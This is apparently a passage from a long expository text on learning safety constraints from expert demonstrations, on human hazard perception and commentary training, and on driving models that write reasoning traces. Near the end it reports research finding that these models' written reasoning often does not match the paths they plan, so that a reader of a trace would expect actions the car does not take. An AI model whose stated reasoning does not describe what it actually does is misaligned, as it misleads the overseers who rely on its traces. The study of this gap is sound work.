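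None of the 42 tasks involved physical danger. The closest evidence in the paper is an earlier study of food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

Judging texts also avoids two of the problems with recordings of dangerous work, missing cues and missing alternatives. The third model could read every word of a story, and the researchers also had the texts that people had rejected or ignored, so a model could compare a successful paper with thousands of unsuccessful ones.

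## Inferring safety constraints from safe demonstrations

Unlike the data Spangher and colleagues had, recordings of dangerous work do not include rejected alternatives. Inverse constraint learning tries to reconstruct them by computing how someone with the expert's goal would have acted if nothing were off limits. When the expert's actual choice was less rewarding, like the courier's detour around the lawn, the method treats it as evidence of a safety constraint.

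The method considers options the demonstrator did not take, such as using the limescale remover left in the cupboard. It needs safe demonstrations, a numerical score for the goal, and a model of what each action would have led to. If the model includes a full bottle of remover when the real one was empty, the program will infer a rule that nobody was following. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, describe information about constraints as "tacitly contained" in an expert's movements.

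### Better paths that the expert did not take

If an expert always chooses the most efficient safe path, every more efficient path must break some rule. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses this idea to produce unsafe examples without anyone having to crash. Its program makes random changes to a demonstrated path and treats as unsafe the versions that are more efficient, physically possible and still reach the goal.

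An unsafe path must contain at least one unsafe point, but it may be unclear which. The program can narrow this down by changing a single point of a safe path. If the new path scores better on the task's objective, the new point must be the unsafe one.

In one test, Chou and colleagues hid a U-shaped unsafe area in a grid of 25 cells. Each cell could be safe or unsafe, so at first there were 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) possible unsafe areas. The table shows how many remained after each demonstration.

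| Demonstrations | Possible areas, using only the safe paths | Possible areas, also using the cheaper paths not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration could distinguish among the last three, because no task had a more efficient path through only one of the two uncertain cells. Chou and colleagues also proved that safe demonstrations can establish only the outer edge of an unsafe area, since any path to the middle must cross the edge first. Knowing the edge is enough to keep a wheeled robot out, but a drone could fly over it and land in the middle.

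### How much evidence one detour gives

People don't always take the best path, so one detour could be a whim. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by making better paths more probable without making them certain. If the goal is to keep the journey short, their model gives

P(route) = e^(−length) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of e^(−length) over all the available routes. Forbidding a route removes its term from *Z* and makes the other routes more probable.

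Suppose there are two routes, of length 4 and 6, and the expert takes the longer one. If both routes are open, the expert makes this choice with probability e^(−6) / (e^(−4) + e^(−6)), or about 0.12. If the short route is forbidden, the probability is 1. The detour is therefore about 8.4 times as likely if the short route is forbidden than if it is open, and three independent detours are about 590 times as likely.

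Now suppose the two routes have lengths 6 and 12, and the hazard is on the longer one. The expert takes the route of length 6, but would have done so with probability 0.9975 even if both were safe. Each trip therefore favours the constraint by only 1.0025 to 1, and it would take about 2,600 trips to reach 590 to 1.

The full formula also includes a factor for how strictly the expert pursues the goal. Doubling it raises the evidence from one detour around the short route to about 56 to 1. But the expert would then have to make more than a million trips to provide the same evidence as before about the hazard on the long route. The better the expert is at planning, the less can be learned from a recording about dangers the expert had no reason to approach.

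Those dangers matter when roadworks close the usual route and leave only the long one. An expert could supply the missing knowledge in a sentence. If experts are 20 times as likely to warn of a real hazard as of an imaginary one, a single warning provides as much evidence as about 1,200 trips. A false warning could go uncorrected for a long time, because the expert would disprove it only by taking the long route, which happens about once in 400 trips. A false assurance would be worse, since the system would rely on it as soon as the roadworks began.

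Scobee and Sastry's program looks for the constraint that rules out the most probable paths without ruling out any demonstrated one. They tested it on people walking around an obstacle. The program first learned people's usual preferences from walks across the empty space, then used later walks to detect the obstacle.

This program rejects a constraint after a single recorded violation, which is a problem if experts sometimes break their own rules or luck affects the outcome. McPherson and colleagues extended the method to systems that involve chance and also estimated how much risk the expert accepts. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) infers limits that hold on average, such as using no more than three units of energy per run. Such limits suit fuel use better than collisions because individual runs can still exceed them.

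### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

A program can compare constraints one by one on a small grid, but not for a robot with many joints. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, instead alternate between two optimisation problems. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. *J*(*π*, *f*) is the total of a quantity *f* that policy *π* collects in an average run. *f* can be the known reward *r* or a candidate constraint *c*, which assigns a cost to states and actions. The expert's policy is *π*ᴱ.

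In simplified form, round *n* has two steps:

- **Inner step:** find the policy *π*ₙ that maximises *J*(*π*, *r*), subject to *J*(*π*, *c*ₙ) ≤ *δ*.
- **Outer step:** find the constraint *c*ₙ₊₁ that maximises the average of *J*(*π*ᵢ, *c*) − *J*(*π*ᴱ, *c*) over all the policies *π*₁ to *π*ₙ found so far.

The inner step finds the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its cost under the current constraint to at most *δ*. The outer step finds the constraint that assigns the policies from the inner step the highest cost relative to the expert's.

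In the courier's case, the constraint starts at zero everywhere, so the inner step produces a policy that crosses the grass. The outer step then raises the constraint's value on the grass, because the policy crosses it and the courier does not. The next policy might go through a flower bed, and the outer step would raise the value there too. The two steps repeat until no available constraint separates the computed policies from the courier's.

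Kim and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, at least one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. That constraint may still be wrong where neither the expert nor the policy goes. In simulations with a four-legged robot, the program recovered a speed limit and a boundary line, but the researchers had already specified the relevant quantity, speed for the first and position for the second.

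A system that has learned a constraint can plan its own way back after a mistake, whereas small errors can build up in plain imitation. If the constraint is correct, the system can also apply it to a new goal.

### What several tasks add

A constraint learned from a single task is often far too strict. The policies in the inner step usually include some randomness, so they eventually reach every part of the environment, while the expert stays near one route. The outer step can then separate the policies from the expert by forbidding every place the expert did not visit. A robot that learned from one courier's walk to one house might treat every other street as dangerous, because the program cannot distinguish streets the courier avoided from streets the courier had no reason to take.

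Kim and colleagues therefore combined demonstrations of different tasks that shared a constraint. They used a simulated maze with ten tasks, each ending at a different goal or starting from a different corner. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalized for it, so the program had to infer where they were. When it learned from only one task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the ten constraints also failed. When the program learned from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the walls.

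Kim and colleagues give a condition for recovering a constraint exactly. It requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and every expert must go right to the limit the constraint allows. A grid of 25 cells with four possible moves in each would need 100 such policies. They consider exact recovery unrealistic and show instead that, with enough tasks, the learned constraint will work well on average for new tasks of the same kind. It can still fail on a rare task.

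The choice of tasks also affects how accurately a program infers constraints. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a program that estimates its uncertainty about the constraint and uses that estimate to choose start and finish points that will make the next demonstration informative. In simulations and on real hardware, it inferred constraints more accurately than a version that picked these points at random. An interviewer using the critical decision method similarly asks about the incidents most likely to reveal expertise.

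### States from which failure is inevitable

Even with perfect data, safe demonstrations do not reveal exactly what the expert was trying to avoid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sets of states. For a driver who must not hit a tree, the failure set contains the states in which the car has hit it. The backward reachable tube contains those states and also every state from which the driver can no longer be sure of avoiding the tree, whatever they do. A car heading for the tree at full speed from one metre away is in the tube but not yet in the failure set.

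The researchers first prove that an expert who avoids the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the whole tube:

1. A policy that never fails can never enter the tube, because failure would then be inevitable.
2. A policy that never enters the tube can never fail, because the tube contains all the failure states.
3. The same policies are therefore allowed in both cases, and the best of them is the same.

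Safe behaviour alone therefore cannot distinguish the two sets. The second part of the proof shows which of them the learning procedure finds. In the first round there is no constraint, and the learner's policy is random enough to visit every state with some probability. The expert's policy is also somewhat random, so it visits every state outside the tube but none inside it. The researchers give each state *s* the score that best separates the two policies:

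*c*(*s*) = log(how often the learner visits *s* / how often the expert visits *s*)

If the learner visits a state ten times as often as the expert, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. If the expert never visits it, the score is infinite. The states with infinite scores are exactly those in the tube.

The proof assumes perfect optimisation and an expert who sometimes enters every state that is still safe, but real experts leave a margin. If drivers always brake early, they never enter some states they could have survived. In the demonstrations, these states look the same as those in the tube, so the learned constraint will include them too.

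Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle of radius 1. An agile version could vary its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a less agile version by up to 0.7. Each version had about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The researchers calculated the true tubes from the equations of motion, on a grid of 8 million points.

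For both cars, the learned constraint looked much like the calculated tube, and it was larger for the less agile car even though the obstacle was the same. The researchers attribute the errors to places the demonstrations hardly covered. The experiment tested only a simple vehicle with one obstacle, so the proof is stronger evidence. The experiment also helps explain why earlier researchers could think they had recovered the obstacle itself. They often used agile robots, which can turn away or stop so quickly that the tube is barely larger than the failure set.

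### Using a car's limit on a truck

The tube depends on the vehicle as well as the obstacle. A vehicle that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, and a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50.

Recordings of expert car drivers could teach a system that 20 m/s is too fast within 25 metres of a wall. Suppose engineers install this limit in a truck as a check on its current speed and distance. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the truck passes the check, but even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at almost 13 m/s.

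The car's limit is safe for the truck if the truck's planner also accounts for how well the truck brakes. The planner then predicts that the truck would later enter the forbidden states, and starts braking at 50 metres. Qadri and colleagues warn that this kind of transfer can make a less agile vehicle needlessly cautious, although it does not in the braking example. Applying the truck's limit to the car does cause excess caution, because the car must then keep 50 metres away when it needs only 25.

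The researchers suggest learning constraints from vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the states that all of them avoid, which should come closer to the failure set. A person could also say "Don't hit the wall", which names the failure and holds for any vehicle. But like the rule about leaving before the roof collapses, it is of little use to someone who cannot tell when it is nearly too late. The tube contains that information, but only for one vehicle.

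Engineers can use a learned tube in a safety filter, which changes a controller's actions only as much as safety requires. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) used a learned constraint to label simulated runs as safe or unsafe, then trained a filter on the labels. They tested the filter on four simulated systems, including a car and a quadrotor drone. It performed better than two earlier methods and about as well as a filter trained on correct labels. They suggest that the approach could help with dangers that are hard to define formally, such as tailgating.

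### Goals that look like constraints

All these methods depend on knowing the expert's goal. Gaurav and colleagues explain that it is difficult to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. If the courier takes the path for the view, a program that assumes speed is the only goal will wrongly infer a rule against crossing the lawn. Yang and Sibai point out the same weakness in their method, which may classify safe states as unsafe when the expert departs from the assumed controller for a harmless reason.

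Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the opposite case, in which the constraints are known and the program must infer the reward. Their simplest example has two actions, which could stand for a driver's choice between a slow road and a fast one worth 2 points more. With no restriction, the model driver would take the fast road on 88% of days, but a rule limits its use to 75%, so the driver takes it on exactly 75%.

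A driver with no rule would also take the fast road on 75% of days if it were worth only 1.1 points more. An observer who did not know about the rule could not tell a strong preference held back by a limit from a weak preference with no limit. If a new bypass makes the fast road worth another point, the driver with the rule still takes it on 75% of days, while the driver with no rule takes it on 89%. A system that had learned the weak preference instead of the rule would then start breaking the rule.

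Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that this ambiguity arises whenever a constraint is active, meaning the expert is right at the limit. Making the restricted behaviour more rewarding would then not change what the expert does, so its true reward cannot be inferred from the demonstrations. They also proved that a learned reward is guaranteed to work under any new limit, and under slightly different dynamics, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. A follow-up, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example in which the expert is only approximately optimal and the learned reward performs very poorly in a new environment.

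In inverse constraint learning, a constraint leaves evidence only if it changes what the expert does, but a program can then mistake the constraint for a preference. Fixing the goal in advance removes this ambiguity, but any error in the goal then ends up in the learned constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list the conditions for identifying a constraint as an open question and note that most theoretical work has dealt with rewards.

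*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that does not assume a goal. It treats any mixture of the demonstrated behaviours as safe and stays within those mixtures. For example, if two policies each stay within an average fuel limit, a system that follows each half the time will too. The researchers proved that staying within these mixtures guarantees safety, and that learning a reward alone cannot. Kim and colleagues object that a system confined to old behaviour could perform extremely badly on a new task.

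### What unsafe examples add

An expert who watches a run and says "that was unsafe" provides information that no safe demonstration contains. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) uses only this kind of judgement, a yes or no for a whole run or for its first part. The program needs no expert demonstrations and no definition of the danger.

A label shows that something went wrong but not when. If a run was acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the violation began between steps 21 and 40. Low and colleagues train a model to give every step a factor between 0 and 1, and multiply the factors to get the probability that the run is still acceptable. A run with factors of 1, 0.98, 0.1 and 1 has a probability of about 0.1, with most of the drop coming from the third step. Steps that are also common in acceptable runs tend to get factors near 1.

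In 12 simulated tasks, the method reliably learned policies that respected the hidden limits, and it needed far fewer labels than another method that started with equally little information. The researchers caution that the factors, though useful for training, may not match the true cost of each step. The method also requires someone to let unsafe runs happen, which is easy in a simulator and was possible with the Army's disarmed mines, but is not possible in surgery.

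### Learning constraints without unsafe data

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a learned model to generate unsafe examples. The program learns how the robot moves from safe demonstrations. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, makes small random changes to the actions, and predicts the results. If a changed version has a higher predicted reward than the original, the program marks it as unsafe.

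The predicted reward must include the value of what comes afterwards, since a greedy move can raise the reward briefly but leave the robot badly placed. Suppose the expert is optimal and some alternative has a higher predicted reward. If the alternative were safe, the expert could have followed it, continued safely and done better, which contradicts the assumption that the expert is optimal. The alternative must therefore break a constraint.

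The researchers compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. They scored both methods in four simulated mazes by dividing the overlap between the learned and true unsafe areas by the total area the two covered. The new method averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE averaged 0.43. The table shows how much time a robot spent in the unsafe area when it planned its route with each constraint.

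| Maze | ICSDICE | New method | True constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

The robot sometimes cut corners even when it was given the true constraint, so part of the remaining error comes from the steering. The new method's results also varied widely between runs in the first two mazes. On five more complex simulated robots, the method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. That is a large improvement, but a robot that spends 8% of its time in a forbidden area is not safe.

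Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe examples depend on how well the learned model predicts movement outside the demonstrations. The model was trained only on safe runs, so it is least reliable where the danger is. If an error makes a harmless action look more rewarding than the expert's, the program will forbid it. An error in the other direction can cause the program to allow a dangerous shortcut.

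In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) describe a program that gives each action a value combining the expected reward with an estimate of how safe the resulting states are. This lets the program balance caution against reward, but because they do not try to recover the constraint, there is no explicit rule for a person to check.

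None of these methods can infer a constraint on something that the recording lacks. A program given only the time and the position of the cook's pan of oil might learn a time limit, which would fail on a hotter stove. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) describes a way to learn constraints from visual demonstrations, but these would not record the smell of the oil.

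A little outside knowledge can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues specified the form of the constraint, such as "do not go back past a certain point", and the program estimated the number. From one demonstration, it estimated a simulated runner's limit as −2.98, when the true value was −3.0. An expert might similarly state the kind of limit and use the recording to estimate the number, which people often find harder to put into words. For a four-legged robot, whose demonstration fitted the assumption of optimal behaviour less well, the estimate was −2.05 instead of −3.0, an error on the cautious side. ICSDICE, given the same form and more data, estimated −3.99, which would have let the robot go well into the forbidden area.

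## Driving: hazards, spoken commentary and reasoning models

Police drivers and other advanced drivers learn to say aloud, as they drive, what they can see, what might happen and what they will do about it. For example, a driver might say that a pedestrian at the kerb may step out, so they are slowing down. A recording of such a drive includes the driver's reasons, which the programs that infer safety constraints from demonstrations never had. Psychologists have tested whether this commentary makes people better at noticing danger. Engineers have built driving systems that similarly write out their reasoning before they choose a path.

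### What hazard perception tests measure

Hazard perception is the ability to anticipate what is about to happen on the road. In most tests, people watch film of a road from the driver's position and press a button as soon as they notice a hazard. *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, a study by the British transport research company TRL, compared 105 people who had held a licence for at least ten years with 73 who did not yet have one. Both groups watched 16 animated clips from the official UK test and earned more points for noticing a hazard earlier. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 points out of 100 and those without a licence averaged 48.3, a modest gap given the large difference in experience.

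A button press shows when somebody reacted but not what they reacted to. A person who is more sensitive to risk may also score differently without being any better at spotting hazards (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026, *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*). A hazard prediction test avoids much of this problem by asking people what will happen next. *Evaluating hazard perception and prediction across different countries* (Ventsislavova, 2025) reports that cultural differences affect prediction tests less and that scores on them correlate with crash involvement.

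Raftery and Wundersitz also report that drivers who pass a hazard perception test on the first attempt are less likely to crash than those who need three or more. They consider the evidence limited, and other differences between the groups, such as how carefully they drive, may explain part of the relationship.

Real footage limits the test to hazards that occurred during filming. Staged or animated clips can show almost any hazard, but they may lack the early signs that would let a good driver anticipate it. Designers can include only the signs they know about, so they could easily leave out a cue that experts use without realising it.

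### Where experienced drivers look

An eye tracker might show which parts of a scene an expert relies on. *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience?* (Robbins and Chapman, 2019) reviewed 18 studies that compared drivers with less than three years' experience and drivers with more, 13 of which had enough data to pool. The experienced drivers searched more widely from side to side. The two groups did not differ overall in how long they looked at each point, how many points they looked at or how far their gaze moved up and down.

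Huestegge, Skottke and colleagues (2009), in *The development of hazard perception*, divided the reaction to a hazard into the time before a driver first looks at it and the time from that look to the response. They showed 90 photographs of traffic to 20 experienced and 20 inexperienced drivers, who pressed a key whenever they would have braked. The experienced drivers responded faster overall but did not look at the hazard any sooner, so their advantage came between the first look and the key press. Both groups chose to brake in about the same share of the scenes.

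The null result has several limitations. The photographs showed no movement, so nobody could spot a hazard early from a car drifting towards the kerb or a child changing pace. With 20 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a small difference. The experienced drivers were also older, with an average age of 24 compared with 18 for the other group.

*Driving experience and the acquisition of visual information* (Crundall, 1999) reports that eye movements differed with experience when people drove on a real road, but hardly at all when they watched films of hazards. Crundall suspected that experienced drivers were noticing more at the edges of their vision, which an eye tracker cannot detect. In later experiments, people watched the same films and pressed a button whenever a light appeared away from where they were looking. Everyone became worse at noticing the lights when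 a hazard appeared. The experienced drivers' attention to the edges fell further than the learners' but recovered in a split second, while the learners took more than two seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 28 metres.

A driving log could therefore completely record the driver's gaze and still leave out much of the skill. Two drivers can look at the same van at the same moment, and only one may notice the cyclist beside it.

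### Speaking while watching for hazards

Asking drivers to talk should reveal some of what the eye tracker misses, but talking can also change how they perform. Young, Chapman and Crundall (2014), in *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses*, asked people to give a live commentary during a hazard perception test. In the first experiment, the speakers took significantly longer to respond to hazards than an untrained group who watched in silence. The researchers then tried a clipped commentary, which they hoped would be less demanding, but it was no better than the full version. People giving either kind responded more slowly and less accurately than people who said nothing.

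The speakers first looked at the hazard as early as the silent group did. They also looked at each point for less time, which the researchers took as a sign of a more active search. The delay arose after the first look, at the stage where Huestegge and colleagues found that experience helped.

The speakers in the first experiment had also heard an expert's commentary beforehand, so the effects of hearing commentary and giving it could not be told apart. *Commentary driver training* (Young, Crundall and Chapman, 2017) separated the two. Its 46 participants watched a 30-minute film of driving, about half with an expert's commentary and the rest with the sound off. Everyone pressed a key at each hazard, so that the group without sound also had a reason to pay attention. They then watched three sets of test clips. Half of each group gave their own commentary during the first two sets, and everyone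 was silent for the third.

In the first set only, people who had heard the expert and then stayed silent found more hazards than silent people who had not heard the expert. In the first two sets, people who had heard the expert and then spoke found fewer hazards and responded more slowly than people who spoke without hearing the expert. Speaking without having heard the expert did no measurable harm. In the third set, all four groups were equally accurate and fast.

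The researchers had expected untrained commentary to take less effort because it follows fewer rules about what to say and how. People trying to copy an expert's commentary have to fit their thoughts into its form while the road keeps changing. The speakers looked at hazards later than the silent groups in the second set but sooner in the third, a less consistent result than in the earlier study. Each group had only 9 to 12 people in the main comparisons, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

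If giving a full explanation slows a driver's responses, recording experts while they explain their driving will capture worse driving than they would otherwise produce. The participants were ordinary drivers who had held a licence for two and a half years on average, so a police driver with long practice at commentary may be slowed less. Observation with recall avoids the problem because the driver talks only afterwards, while watching the film.

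### Commentary as training

Commentary looks more useful when people practise it before the test. Isler, Starkey and Williamson, in *Video-based road commentary training improves hazard perception of young drivers*, had eight drivers aged 18 or 19 comment aloud on the hazards in 12 film clips. Sixteen other drivers of the same age watched either the same clips without commenting or television commercials. Eight experienced drivers also did the commentary training. Before and after these sessions, everyone took a test in which they clicked a mouse at each hazard and then named it, while keeping a moving dot inside a square to imitate the effort of steering.

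| Group | Hazards found before | Hazards found after |
|---|---|---|
| Young drivers with commentary training | 73.1% | 77.2% |
| Young drivers without it | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| Experienced drivers with commentary training | 87.5% | 75.0% |

The second test was evidently harder, because even the experienced drivers did worse on it. The trained young drivers caught up with the experienced drivers, while the untrained young drivers did much worse than both. The manuscript gives two different average reaction times for the trained young drivers after training, 7.66 and 6.83 seconds, so its figures for hazards found are better evidence than its figures for speed.

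*Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator* (Crundall, Andrews and colleagues, 2010) found that commentary training helped learner drivers too. A later review, *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024), pooled studies of many kinds of hazard training and found moderate to large improvements, though the methods varied widely. It recommends training that actively engages people.

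Part of the benefit credited to commentary may come from keeping trainees engaged. In many of the earlier studies, the comparison group watched the training film without sound and had no task. When Young and colleagues (2017) gave their comparison group a task, the advantage of hearing the expert disappeared after one set of clips. However, their participants heard a commentary, while participants in Isler and colleagues' study produced one, and the two studies tested different skills with different films.

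A better test score doesn't guarantee safer driving either. Raftery and Wundersitz found little evidence that hazard training reduces crashes, and warned that it may help people pass the test without lowering their risk.

### What driving logs leave out

A company developing self-driving cars can record far more driving than any learner will ever see, but most of it is uneventful. In nuScenes, a widely used public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, driving straight on and making regular turns account for about 90% of manoeuvres, so a system that handled only those correctly would still be right about nine times in ten. About 88% of the scenes take place in daylight, and the top speed is about 60 km/h.

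Failures are even rarer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* that driving data contain many successful manoeuvres but few dangerous failures and few recoveries from them.

This shortage matters because an imitating system's small mistakes compound as they take it away from the situations in its recordings, a problem that engineers call covariate shift. In 2010 the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad the effect can be. Suppose that a system makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step while it is in situations like the expert's, and that each bad step costs at most 1. Over a task of *T* steps, its expected extra cost can be as high as

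*ε* × *T*²

The square appears because an early mistake can spoil every step that follows. If a system errs once in 1,000 steps and recovers at once, it will make an average of 0.01 bad steps in a 10-step task and 0.1 in a 100-step task, which is ten times as many. If it never recovers, every step from the first mistake onwards is bad. The averages become about 0.055 and 4.9, so the longer task has almost 90 times as many bad steps.

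This is a worst case, and many steering errors are easy to correct, but the system still has to learn how to correct them. Dean Pomerleau, who trained a neural network to steer a van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, realised that a person who kept the van in the middle of the road would never show the network how to get back there. So he shifted and rotated the camera images as if the van had strayed, and calculated the steering that would bring it back.

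In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a more general remedy called DAgger. The system drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into, and engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the system, and repeat. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the system's expected total error then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. In 2018 researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, altered recorded paths to create near misses and collisions, and trained a system to avoid them.

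Geometry is enough to work out how to steer a van back to the middle of an empty road, but not what to do when a lane is closed and a lorry is coming the other way.

### Reasoning about rare scenes

Some newer driving systems write a reasoning trace, a text that describes the scene and the intended action, before they produce a path. Their designers hope that a system that can reason about a closed lane will cope with one even if its training data contain few examples. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested this on KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 nine-second driving scenes that they recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The collection concentrates on roadworks, accidents, closed roads, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h,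 but also includes some ordinary driving at junctions.

Each model received camera images, the car's recent movement and an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and had to plan the next five seconds of driving. The researchers scored each plan by the reference path it most resembled. A path like the expert's earned up to 10 points, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignored the instruction up to 4. Leaving the road earned 1 point and crashing earned 0. Plans that resembled none of these paths usually earned 3.5, and jerky or winding plans lost a point or two.

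On the 400 test scenes, three driving models that do not write reasoning averaged 2.74, 3.29 and 3.52. The four that do averaged 3.13 (AutoVLA), 3.91 (OneVL), 4.69 (Alpamayo 1.5) and 5.06 (Alpamayo 2). AutoVLA scored below two of the three models without written reasoning. The best average is between the score for ignoring the instruction and the score for carrying it out at the wrong speed.

The researchers then compared the models' written reasoning with the paths they planned. They added six more reasoning models, three designed for robots and three for general use. A small language model extracted four actions from each reasoning trace: steering and acceleration for the first three seconds, and the same for the last two. The researchers checked these actions against the planned path. They also used a simple model of how a car moves to build a second path from the written actions alone,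 and scored it the same way.

| Model | Score of planned path | Scenes where all four actions matched | Written actions scored higher | Score when following written actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 86% | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 80% | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 46% | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 38% | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 76% | 4.01 |
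| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 68% | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 80% | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 61% | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33% | 68% | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 30% | 85% | 3.89 |

The fourth column leaves out ties. The models failed to carry out at least one written action in 50% to 97% of scenes. This measure is strict, because one mismatch out of four counts as a disagreement. Alpamayo 2 carried out 56% of its written actions on average, but all four in only 14% of scenes. The three general-purpose models had similar results when they reasoned in Spanish or Chinese. Misread traces are unlikely to explain much of these mismatches, since the language program handled paraphrases well in a separate test.

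For eight of the ten models, the written action was usually better than the path the model produced, and following it raised the average score. Wagner and colleagues describe these models as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder", where the decoder is the part that produces the path. The two Alpamayo models were exceptions. They planned best but rarely did what they had written, and following it would have made their driving worse.

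The comparison somewhat favored the written actions, because the researchers tuned their model of the car on expert paths from other scenes in the same dataset. The ten models had no such tuning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching how sharply these drivers typically brake or turn, rather than from better decisions. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the improvement was also smaller than the variation between runs.

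### Whether the written reasons guide the car

The researchers next tested the four driving models without their reasoning. Three planned slightly better and one slightly worse, and no score changed by more than 0.16 points. Alpamayo 2 went from 5.06 to 5.10. The best reasoning models' advantage over the others therefore cannot come from the reasoning they produce while driving. These models also differ from the others in design and training, and any of those differences could explain the advantage.

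The researchers also made the two Alpamayo models choose words increasingly at random until the traces were nonsense. The match between words and actions fell sharply, but the planning scores fell much less. The models still had images of the road and apparently relied on them more than on their own text. The researchers could not run this test fairly on the other two driving models. In OneVL, a separate component writes the text, and that text plays no part in choosing the path.

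OneVL's text therefore resembles the reasons people gave in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, which could sound plausible without describing what had caused the choice. Because a sensible explanation is not evidence that it guided the action, researchers have to change the explanation and see whether the action changes.

A model trained to produce both expert drivers' reasons and their driving may become good at each without connecting them. It could write that the lane ahead is closed and that it will slow down, and then keep its speed. Wagner and colleagues argue that reasoning traces are more useful for checking a model than people had assumed, because they often describe good decisions. But in this example, an inspector who read only the trace would expect the car to brake.

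However, the results do not show that reasons are useless in training, because Wagner and colleagues tested the models as their makers had released them and did not compare models trained with and without reasons. The young drivers who practised commentary did better in a later test in which they gave no commentary. A model might similarly learn from written reasons during training and then not need to write them while driving. The experts' reasoning in the dataset could be used to test this idea.

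One way to make the reasons affect the driving is to carry out the written action directly, as the researchers did with their model of the car. Words and actions then nearly always match, but the driving can be no better than the reasoning, and both Alpamayo models performed worse as a result. Another way is to give the planner the explanation as an input. In *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026), a model that can interpret images describes the hazards in each scene, assigns a risk level, and recommends a manoeuvre with a reason for it. The planner combines this text with the camera images and the car's recent movement. Tang and colleagues report that the system planned better than recent rivals on a set of rare scenes, and that each of its main parts contributed. But the explanations were written by a model, not an experienced driver, and the researchers prepared them in advance, whereas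 a car on the road would need them within moments.

### Learning from unsafe paths near the expert's

Engineers can show a system examples of dangerous paths instead of explaining why those paths are dangerous. When an expert does not take a better path, programs that infer constraints treat that path as unsafe. NegWAM, a driving method by Zhang and colleagues, checks each path directly.

The researchers start with a model that has learned from expert driving to predict the next few seconds of video and the path to take. For each training scene, they search a library of about 16,000 paths for those that stay close to the expert's. A computer program tests each one against the recorded traffic and road layout, and gives a score of zero to any that fails badly, for example by causing a collision or leaving the road. They keep the failed paths that average 0.3 to 1 metre from the expert's, and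 found at least one for 86% of the training scenes.

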